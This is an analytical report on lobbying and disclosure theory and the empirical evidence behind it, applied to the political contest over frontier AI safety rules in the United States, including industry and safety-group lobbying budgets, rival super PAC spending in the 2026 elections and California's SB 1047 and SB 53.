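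A sophisticated regulator may not need competition between groups. If companies with good test results always publish them, the regulator can infer that a company that publishes nothing has bad results. To infer this, the regulator must know what the company wants and that it has results to publish. A regulator that believes only what it sees depends more on the company's opponents. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally reveal the truth to such a regulator, but can if the groups' interests are sufficiently opposed.

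Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that, whatever the truth is, some group must want it known. That group must also have the evidence. Vaccari (2023) notes that relying on interested parties works when they are well informed and have too much to lose by misreporting. If only the company has the test results, its opponents may badly want the regulator to see them but be unable to provide them.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that competition can also backfire when disclosure is costly. Suppose a company's evidence suggests an 80 percent chance that its product is safe. If it publishes nothing, the regulator will put the chance at 70 percent. Publishing would raise the regulator's estimate by 10 percentage points, but it would also reveal trade secrets worth as much to the company as that increase, so the company is indifferent between publishing and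 staying silent.

Now suppose a second group may also provide evidence. The company trusts its own evidence, so it expects the second group's evidence to move the regulator part of the way toward 80 percent, say to 75 percent on average. Publishing would then gain the company only 5 points, so it doesn't publish. Kartik and colleagues show that losing the company's evidence can leave the regulator worse off overall, even if the second group's interests are opposed to the company's.

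The effect reverses if hiding evidence costs money. In 2015, for example, the US road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Suppose a company's evidence suggests only a 50 percent chance that its product is safe, but the regulator would estimate 60 percent if the company stayed silent. If the company considers the expected fine as bad as a 10-point drop in that estimate, it is again indifferent between publishing and hiding the evidence. When a second group may provide evidence, the company expects the regulator's estimate after silence to be lower, perhaps 55 percent. Hiding the evidence now gains the company only 5 points for the same expected fine, so it publishes. Penalties for concealment therefore make outside groups more useful, because the groups' evidence then encourages companies to disclose more of their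 own.

### Paying someone to look for each side's evidence

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the groups already have evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider how to get people to search for it. They argue that two biased investigators may do better than one impartial one, which may explain why courts use opposing lawyers and governments have ministries with conflicting missions.

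Tirole presented an early version of the argument in his 1993 paper. In it, a government must choose between policy A, policy B and the status quo. One piece of evidence may favor A and another may favor B. The government chooses A if it sees only the evidence for A, B if it sees only the evidence for B, and the status quo if it sees both or neither. It pays investigators according to its decision because the quality of evidence is hard to define in a contract.

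Suppose looking for either piece of evidence costs $240,000 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. A single investigator receives the same bonus if the government adopts A or B, and nothing if it keeps the status quo. Searching only for evidence for A earns the bonus 60 percent of the time. Searching for both earns it only 48 percent of the time, because the two pieces cancel out if both turn up. The second search costs another $240,000 and makes the bonus less likely. Tirole shows that when searches succeed more than half the time, no set of bonuses based on the decision will make one person do both searches.

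Two advocates solve this problem. Each looks for evidence for one side and receives a bonus only if that side wins. An advocate wins when their own search succeeds and the rival's fails, which happens 24 percent of the time, so a $1 million bonus just covers the cost of searching.

The drawback is that advocates will hide evidence that hurts their own side. The government may keep the status quo because one advocate hid evidence and the other found none, even though an impartial investigator might have reported what the first one hid.

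Timing can also weaken the second advocate's motivation. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) point out in *Sequential Advocacy* that if evidence for A appears early, the advocate for B can at best restore the status quo. That advocate will stop searching unless the government also pays advocates when the status quo is kept, which rewards those who did nothing. The government can avoid some of this expense by having the two sides search one after the other, but the decision then takes longer or rests on less evidence. Many European governments prepare budgets this way, with spending ministries first arguing for more money and the finance ministry then looking for reasons to cut it.

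Advocacy groups usually get their money from donors, who may pay for research even when it doesn't change a decision. But donors can't make up for a lack of access to data. Suppose an advocate's chance of finding evidence falls from 60 percent to 2 percent because the company controls the data, while the company's chance stays at 60 percent. The advocate then wins 0.8 percent of the time and would need a bonus of $30 million to justify the same search.

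### Lobbying to answer the other side

Lobbyists often approach legislators who already agree with them. *Counteractive Lobbying* (Austen-Smith and Wright, 1994) suggests that they may do this to counteract what opposing groups have told those legislators or are about to tell them. Some lobbying would then produce no visible change in policy, because its purpose is to keep a vote from changing.

Suppose a legislator leans toward the testing rule for frontier AI models, and a developer brings a study showing that the tests would delay useful products. Safety advocates who hadn't planned to lobby this legislator now have a reason to bring their own study. If the developer had stayed away, they could have spent that time on someone else.

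Neither side gains much from lobbying a legislator whose vote is almost certain. According to Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the formal model therefore implies that the only allies groups lobby are weak ones, and that they lobby these allies no more than weak opponents and less than undecided legislators. Hall and Deardorff object that real lobbyists mostly lobby their allies and seldom lobby undecided legislators. They think most lobbying is a kind of subsidy, in which groups give legislators who already agree with them research, political intelligence and labor to help them achieve more.

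Their account also fits the fact that legislators regularly welcome public-interest groups that have no campaign money and few members. This would be puzzling if lobbying were mainly an exchange of money for votes. But a group needs useful information both to counteract an opponent and to assist an ally. If only a product's maker has the main facts about it, the group can offer legal or political analysis but may be unable to answer a claim about how the product behaves.

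### A developer's dangerous-capability results

Frontier developers test whether their AI systems can do dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. None of the works above discusses these tests, so what follows is an inference from their models.

Suppose an agency can see a developer's results and reports to legislators. Proof of danger leads to a ban on releasing the model, and proof of safety leads to unrestricted release. An unrestricted release is worth $80 million to the developer, a release to a limited set of customers $50 million, and no release nothing. A group that opposes the model altogether values a limited release at $10 million more than an unrestricted one, and no release at $30 million more. The developer has a transfer cost of 0.25 and the opponents have a transfer cost of 1. Who wants to buy silence depends on what happens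 when the agency reports no evidence (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Outcome if the agency reports no evidence | Developer's stake in hiding danger | Opponents' stake in hiding safety | Bonus needed for proof of danger | Bonus needed for proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 80 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Limited release | 50 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| No release | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

If the default is limited release, both sides gain when the legislature is uninformed, much like the power company and the environmentalists. If the default is no release, the developer gains nothing by hiding proof of danger, just as a low-cost company gains nothing by pretending to have high costs if Congress will close a high-cost company. But this default also blocks harmless models that nobody can prove safe. Safety is hard to prove because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability,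 but failing to find one may only mean that the test was poor.

Unlike these opponents, advocates who want developers to disclose all results resemble the consumers in Laffont and Tirole's model. They have no reason to buy the agency's silence, so they don't add to the pressure on it to hide evidence. One way to distinguish the two kinds of advocate is to ask whether a group would still want the results published if they were reassuring. The same group may be one kind of advocate on some decisions and the other kind on others, as environmentalists are.

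If a model is dangerous, these advocates want legislators to know, but the developer has the evidence. Milgrom and Roberts's condition then fails even though the two sides' interests are directly opposed. Access to the model or its test results would let advocates supply evidence themselves. A more modest requirement would have developers list the tests they have run. A skeptical regulator could then treat a missing result as a bad sign, which it can't safely do when it doesn't know whether the developer ran the test.

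Developers might respond by skipping tests that could go badly, so the regulator may also have to specify which tests to run. Penalties for hiding results would also help, and by Kartik and colleagues' reasoning they would make outside testing more effective. Without such penalties, a developer that mainly wants to protect trade secrets might publish less once outsiders begin testing its models.

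## What studies of real lobbying contests have found

Researchers have tested these theories on hundreds of bills and agency rules. Many of the studies test whether the side with more money usually wins. The effect of money is hard to establish because a group may give to a legislator who already agrees with it, so money and votes can go together even if the money changed nothing. Kalla and Broockman (2016) point out in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that such comparisons can also understate the influence of money. If a group gives mostly to legislators who are likely to oppose it, its money may win some of them over and still be associated with defeat.

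### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Famous disputes are a poor guide to ordinary lobbying, because most issues get little attention and never reach a vote. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) drew a random sample of organizations from federal lobbying reports, with more active organizations more likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each one which federal issue had most recently come up in their work. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

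*Lobbying and Policy Change* treats everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, whether or not they worked together. Most issues had just two sides, one seeking a change and the other defending existing policy. About 40 percent of the advocates were government officials.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Defending the policy already in place was one of the best predictors of success, and money was a much weaker predictor. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), a paper from the same project, found that rich organizations were no more likely than poor ones to be on the winning side.

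Businesses had more money than citizen groups overall, but on any particular issue the two sides tended to have fairly similar resources, because citizen groups often had business allies. Opposing lobbies therefore offset each other to some extent, but often because industries disagreed among themselves. For example, when banks tried to stop credit unions from taking on more members, the credit unions had a friendly regulator and a small-town image that the banks could not match, and they often won.

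Even a well-funded side with no opponents could lose. In 2000, nearly 100 groups wanted to repeal a 3 percent telephone tax dating from the Spanish-American War. The House passed the repeal with only two votes against it, but the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time. By the next session, the budget surplus that would have paid for the repeal was gone.

The study has two important limits. It covers only issues that somebody was paid to work on, and a review published by the Cato Institute notes that the concerns of the poor were absent from that agenda. It also measures changes in policy, but existing policy may already reflect earlier lobbying victories. For example, an industry that won a favor in 1980 would appear in the sample as a defender of the status quo, if it appeared at all.

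### Groups that usually get their way

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of people at the middle of the income distribution, people near the top, and 43 powerful interest groups and industries. They found that affluent people and interest groups had a substantial effect on policy, while average citizens had almost none once the study accounted for the other two. Business groups as a whole had nearly twice the influence of groups with a mass membership.

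Critics concentrated on the finding about average citizens. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical method tends to underestimate their influence, partly because their views are so similar to those of the affluent. In 2017, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the affluent and the middle disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of these and the middle on 47 percent. This weakens the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but it is little evidence about interest groups. The finding on interest groups is open to a different objection, because Gilens and Page chose the groups partly for their reputation for power, so it is not surprising that policy tended to follow their wishes.

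This selection may also explain why their results differ from the 98-issue study's. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that a small top tier of groups regularly gets what it wants, while the total resources on each side of an issue mostly cancel out. If so, a coalition of many small organizations could match an industry's budget and still have less influence.

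### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) estimated which companies expected to gain or lose from the climate bill by comparing share prices with odds from a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass. They counted a company as a likely winner if its share price tended to rise when the bill's chances rose, and as a likely loser if the price tended to fall. This is more reliable than asking companies, which have reasons to exaggerate their costs.

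Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying by expected losers from a climate bill was more effective than lobbying by expected winners. In the study's model of the contest, all the lobbying together cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent. The study estimates the expected cost to society at $60 billion, which implies that the bill was worth about $460 billion.

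The simple contest model used earlier for the testing rule assumes that a dollar has the same effect on either side. If each dollar from the developers instead had the same effect as two from the supporters, the rule's chance of passing with the whole public organized would fall from 62.5 percent to about 45 percent, even though the supporters would still spend more.

The 13-point estimate depends on the model and comes from a single bill. It also leaves out private companies and advocacy organizations, although McMahon reports in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that listed companies accounted for about 86 percent of the spending. McMahon adds that other events may have affected the bill's outcome, such as the BP oil spill and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority.

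### Who shapes agency rules

Business has a clearer advantage at agencies. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 public comments with what happened to more than 30 federal rules between 1994 and 2001. The final rules tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, but other commenters had no such effect. Business's influence also grew with its share of the comments.

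The White House budget office reviews many rules before agencies issue them, which gives groups another chance to lobby. Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 of these reviews in *Influence and the Administrative Process*. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did. The study cannot fully separate the effect of lobbying from what officials already wanted to do.

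These studies also do not show whether businesses won because they were businesses or because they had more money. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) addressed this by comparing organizations of the same type. They collected 264,709 comments on rules that seven agencies wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and matched 52,672 of them to organizations with known finances.

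Wealthier organizations were more likely to comment, whether they were banks, credit unions, public companies or nonprofits. Nonprofits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, compared with $9 million for those that did not. Twelve percent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 percent of credit unions and 0.2 percent of nonprofits outside banking and industry associations.

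Carpenter and colleagues measured an organization's success by counting the words in phrases of ten or more words that appeared in both its comment and the final rule but not in the draft rule. Wealthier companies scored higher, mostly because their comments contained more technical terms and legal citations. Campaign donations and lobbying spending explained little of the difference. Organizations with more members were no more successful.

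Shared wording is an imperfect sign of influence because the agency and the commenter may have copied the same third document. The measure also includes the introduction to a rule, where officials may discuss comments without acting on them. Carpenter and colleagues cite other research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with mixed results. In one study, organizations that spent more on lobbying were more likely to be named in final rules. In another, resources made no difference to whether a commenter obtained changes.

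Expertise can sometimes make up for a lack of money. One of the five most successful comments in the Dodd-Frank study came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group. The group pointed out that a rule on banks' investments did not cover the investments of their top employees, and the SEC closed the gap as the group had suggested.

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examined individual requirements within rules, such as a deadline or a duty to report. Fan and Yao used AI to match 70,075 comments to the requirements they discussed in 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69 percent of the requirements that at least five commenters addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. But among requirements in the same rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to show an effect, and most revisions were to requirements that nobody had mentioned. The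 agency revised requirements with opponents about as often as those with supporters.

Fan and Yao conclude that the main inequality arises before the agency responds, in who is able to find and contest the important requirements. That fits the Dodd-Frank results on participation. Their evidence about who benefits is weaker, because they had to guess from a comment's title whether it came from an organization. When they used a stricter method, the share of comments classified as coming from organizations fell from 28.6 to 14.4 percent.

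### Experiments with legislators

An experiment can avoid the problem of groups choosing their targets. In 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. Working with Kalla and Broockman, it emailed 191 congressional offices, asking each to meet about a dozen of its local members. All the members were campaign donors, but only the emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices said so. The other emails called them constituents.

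| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether the group got a meeting but a large effect on whom it met. The 12.5 percent represents only eight offices, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The email did not claim that the members had given to the legislator it was sent to, so a donation to that legislator might have had a larger effect. It is unknown whether the meetings changed policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups.

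For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018 to test whether lobbyists can change legislators' positions. In the first, a veterans' advocate briefed randomly chosen legislators in person on bills to help veterans. In the other three, a college's lobbyist or the president of a trade association sent legislators research on education funding and asked them to support the funding on Twitter. None of the lobbying had a detectable effect.

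| Experiment | Public support without the lobbyist's briefing | Public support with it |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Education funding, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Education funding, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Student aid, 2018 | 0% | 0% |

In the first experiment, a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information the advocate had provided, and 26.7 percent of them supported the bills. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trusted the staffer more. But the staffer happened to brief legislators on more popular bills, and adjusting for this reduces the gain to 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Stronger evidence of the staffer's influence comes from an earlier experiment in the same legislature, where similar briefings raised support by about 60 percent.

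In these experiments, lobbyists made contact when the bills were mostly final, but they may have more influence over what goes into a bill or whether it gets a hearing. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, found some support for this in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where groups' positions on each bill are public. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when groups opposed them, and it seemed to work more through control of the agenda than through committee votes.

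Where lobbying takes place may also matter. Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize* reports that 90 percent of 316 state lobbyists surveyed said they had lobbied legislators in places such as restaurants and bars. Camp and colleagues describe a related experiment in California in which lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for an education measure by 12 percentage points. The lobbying worked when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol.

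### Why money may not predict success

Even if lobbying works, spending and success can be uncorrelated. One reason is that opponents respond to each other. If both sides increase their spending together, the odds stay the same. A researcher comparing many issues could then find large differences in spending but no pattern in the results, even though a side that stopped spending would lose.

Defending existing policy is also easier than changing it. Suppose a bill must clear five steps, such as committees and votes in both chambers, with a 70 percent chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is 17 percent. If supporters spend enough to raise the chance at every step to 80 percent, the bill's overall chance nearly doubles, to 33 percent. Opponents can halve the overall chance by halving the chance at a single step.

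Groups also choose when to fight. A developer might ignore nine bills that have no chance of passing and spend $10 million fighting a tenth, cutting its chance of passing from 80 percent to 50 percent. The lobbying would seem to have backfired, because the bill the developer fought would still be more likely to pass than the ones it ignored. Advocates may seem more effective than they are if they put their effort into bills that were likely to pass anyway. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* suggests that groups decide whether to run public pressure campaigns partly based on how likely they think they are to succeed.

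Money may instead buy attention, with the policymaker then deciding on the merits. Cotton (2015), *Competing for Attention*, models a busy policymaker who reviews only the proposals of the groups that contribute most. Groups with better proposals are willing to pay more for a review, so their payments help the policymaker find the best ones. If the policymaker expects rich groups to pay more for the same attention, those groups contribute more but win no more often. The model fits the evidence on donors' access to officials, but it assumes that someone will pay on behalf of every good proposal, which free riding may prevent.

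### Visible and obscure disputes

Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business has more influence when the public is paying less attention. He compared rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, so politicians left much of the work to informal committees and relied on the expertise of corporate managers, who usually got the rules they wanted. Managers had less control over executive pay once it became a public controversy, because politicians could then win votes by opposing them.

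This would help explain why business does better on agency rules, which the public rarely notices, than it did in the 98-issue study. There is also some evidence for it within agencies. Susan Webb Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 interest group comments. The groups had less influence on a rule when Congress was paying attention to it, but the president's attention made no such difference.

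However, issues don't become visible at random. An issue may become visible because business is already losing, or because an accident has turned the public against an industry. Visibility also doesn't guarantee that a diffuse interest will win. The Waxman-Markey bill was among the most visible bills of its time, yet lobbying by its corporate opponents was more effective than lobbying by its corporate supporters. According to Judge-Lord, public-interest coalitions run most pressure campaigns, but members of Congress more often side with coalitions led by business.

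### Which predictions hold up

Olson's theory is most useful for predicting who takes part. Commercial banks were 60 times as likely as the average nonprofit to comment on a Dodd-Frank rule, and they were more likely to comment than credit unions, even those with similar assets. The theory is less useful for predicting who wins once both sides have organized, since rich business groups often lost in Congress.

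Becker's idea that opposing pressures offset each other fits the evidence from legislatures better than the evidence from agencies, where a business group may face no organized opponent. His claim that beneficial policies have an advantage fits the Waxman-Markey bill less well. If the estimates are right, the bill would have done far more good than harm, but lobbying made it less likely to pass. Many of the people it would have helped lived abroad or had not yet been born, so they could not exert the pressure that Becker's model requires.

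The auction models are the hardest to judge. They predict that a group willing to pay more will usually get its way, but the outcomes of the 98 issues don't support this. The cleanest evidence on donations shows that they can buy a meeting with someone important. No study here documented an official trading a policy for money, but such trades would be secret, and an official might act in the hope of a future reward that no record shows.

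Models in which groups supply information have better support, at least for agencies. The Dodd-Frank study suggests that advocates of a testing rule would gain more at an agency from lawyers and engineers than from campaign donations. But they would first have to get a law through Congress, where they would be the side trying to change the status quo.

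## The contest over frontier AI rules in the United States

By the November 2026 elections, California and New York had passed laws on the safety of frontier models, but Congress had not. Developers and safety groups had fought over those state laws, over whether Congress should override them, and over who would sit in Congress. Companies had far more lobbyists throughout, but a few donors gave the safety side enough money to match or outspend its opponents in some elections.

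### Lobbyists and budgets

Federal lobbyists must disclose their clients and the issues they work on. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules, used these disclosures to count the people who lobbied on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles at least once in a year. The count rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, when it made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. Many had several clients. If each lobbyist is counted once per client, companies and trade groups made 5,016 hires in 2025, while unions, universities, advocacy groups and other clients made 1,094.

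This ratio of nearly five to one is only a rough guide to the contest over frontier models. Most of the corporate clients don't build AI, and some want protection from companies that do. The Recording Industry Association of America, for instance, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Few of the unions and universities on the other side lobbied for safety tests.

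Spending by individual companies is more informative. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives these figures for six companies, which together paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | almost $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
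| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta and Alphabet also lobby on child safety, privacy and many other issues. The companies that mainly develop AI spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, which uses a broader count than Issue One, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more in the third quarter than in the same quarter of 2025. The companies' aims differ, and some favor more oversight.

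Safety groups have much smaller lobbying budgets. Americans for Responsible Innovation has the largest, with $2.81 million in federal lobbying spending, according to the legislative tracker Legis1. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent about $420,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's page on the group, though the site could not confirm the figure when it checked. Encode has reported $90,000 across three filings, according to Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*. These amounts cover different periods, but they add up to about $3.3 million, roughly what Meta spends on lobbying in seven weeks.

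Safety advocates' money comes mostly from the kind of patron that Jack Walker found behind citizen groups in 1983. The nonprofit database Impala lists one grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, $2.9 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Encode takes no corporate money and names several foundations among its supporters, including the Future of Life Institute. Most of the institute's wealth came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who in 2021 gave it tokens worth more than $600 million on paper.

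Groups without such a patron can fail quickly. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for safety rules, told supporters that its usual donors had turned it down and it would close within 30 days unless others stepped in. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that groups trying to mobilize ordinary people have received very little money compared with the rest of the AI safety field. Gates used to run such a group, and many of the organizations the post describes are looking for money, but the argument fits Olson's view that a mass membership is the hardest thing for a diffuse interest to build.

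### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future, the first large super PAC devoted to AI, started in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

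Reports of how much Leading the Future has raised vary because some include its affiliated groups. According to NOTUS (2026), the organization said that it and its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The super PAC alone raised $50.1 million that year, according to federal filings cited in Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against hostile candidates in 2024. Such a fund can influence legislators without spending much, because they may avoid positions that would make them its next target. The threat resembles an unpaid offer in a menu auction, but it works only while legislators believe the fund's spending could defeat them.

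Public First formed a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It supports stronger safeguards, and its leader, the former congressman Brad Carson, also sits on the board of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Organizers attributed the surge to anger at Leading the Future's attacks on candidates who favor regulation. Much of the money came from Anthropic, a frontier developer, so this was only partly a case of the public organizing against an industry. According to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter.

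Neither network is fully open about its money. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized it as the only AI nonprofit of its type passing money to super PACs. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

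### The primary in New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight between the networks was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in a heavily Democratic Manhattan district, where the party's June primary effectively decided the seat. Leading the Future had announced in November 2025 that he would be its first target. One of its early ads attacked his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than his work on AI safety.

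Sources disagree about how much each side spent:

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge, from federal filings | | | $21.3 million |
| Stan | about $15 million | more than $8.1 million | about $23 million |
| Earle | $10 million | | |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a combined total for what the two networks spent for or against Bores. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure for each network. If Stan is right about Leading the Future, Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Public First. This differs from Stan's figure for Public First by almost $2 million, which could be due to late filings or different choices about which allied groups to include. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) gives the lowest figure, which covers groups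 affiliated with Anthropic. On any of these figures, the AI money for Bores exceeded the AI money against him.

Bores lost anyway, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he had once worked for Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman whose seat they sought. So Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had singled out, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

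Under the simple contest model, Bores's side had a 55 to 65 percent chance of winning based on spending alone. A side with those odds loses more than a third of the time, so his loss neither confirms nor refutes the model. It does show that eight-figure spending does not guarantee a safety advocate a seat, even in a low-turnout primary.

### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million in 68 House and Senate races over the whole cycle, according to the tracker that Stan cites. Most of it went to primaries. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reported that by late October the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, which would be about $3 million of the two networks' $59 million.

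The total in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers both industries, but most of it is cryptocurrency money. The table shows AI groups' spending in some of the contested races.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), mostly or entirely from Leading the Future's allies | Graham lost |
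| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) from the same group | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary from Public First | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Buckhout lost the general election |
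| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary from Public First | Ricketts won |

Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But it had supported Marques, who lost, and most Republicans whom either network backed in close races were defeated. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. In a year like that, Republicans in close races tend to lose whatever their backers' position on AI.

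AI was seldom voters' main concern. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a national poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22 percent for the economy. Campaigns still thought AI mattered, and technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. Hashim and colleagues suggest that AI affected votes mainly through worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption. They also mention Carson's argument that a small group of intensely concerned voters can decide an election.

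Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. That money could hardly have changed who won, but it may have bought goodwill. Sledge suggested that the group may want a few friends in Congress, because a few members can be enough to stop a bill. Kalla and Broockman's experiment on donors' access to officials makes this plausible. Any effect would appear in committee decisions from 2027 on.

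### California's two bills

The first major contest over a frontier safety law took place in California in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and to be able to shut their models down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

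Wiener weakened the bill considerably in August 2024, partly in response to comments from Anthropic. The amendments removed a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to the government about safety plans. They also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

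The opponents had lost in the legislature, but as defenders of existing policy they needed to win at only one step.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report emphasized transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. A summer 2025 version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. Encode sponsored this bill too, along with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups still objected to state rules, and OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European standards instead. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

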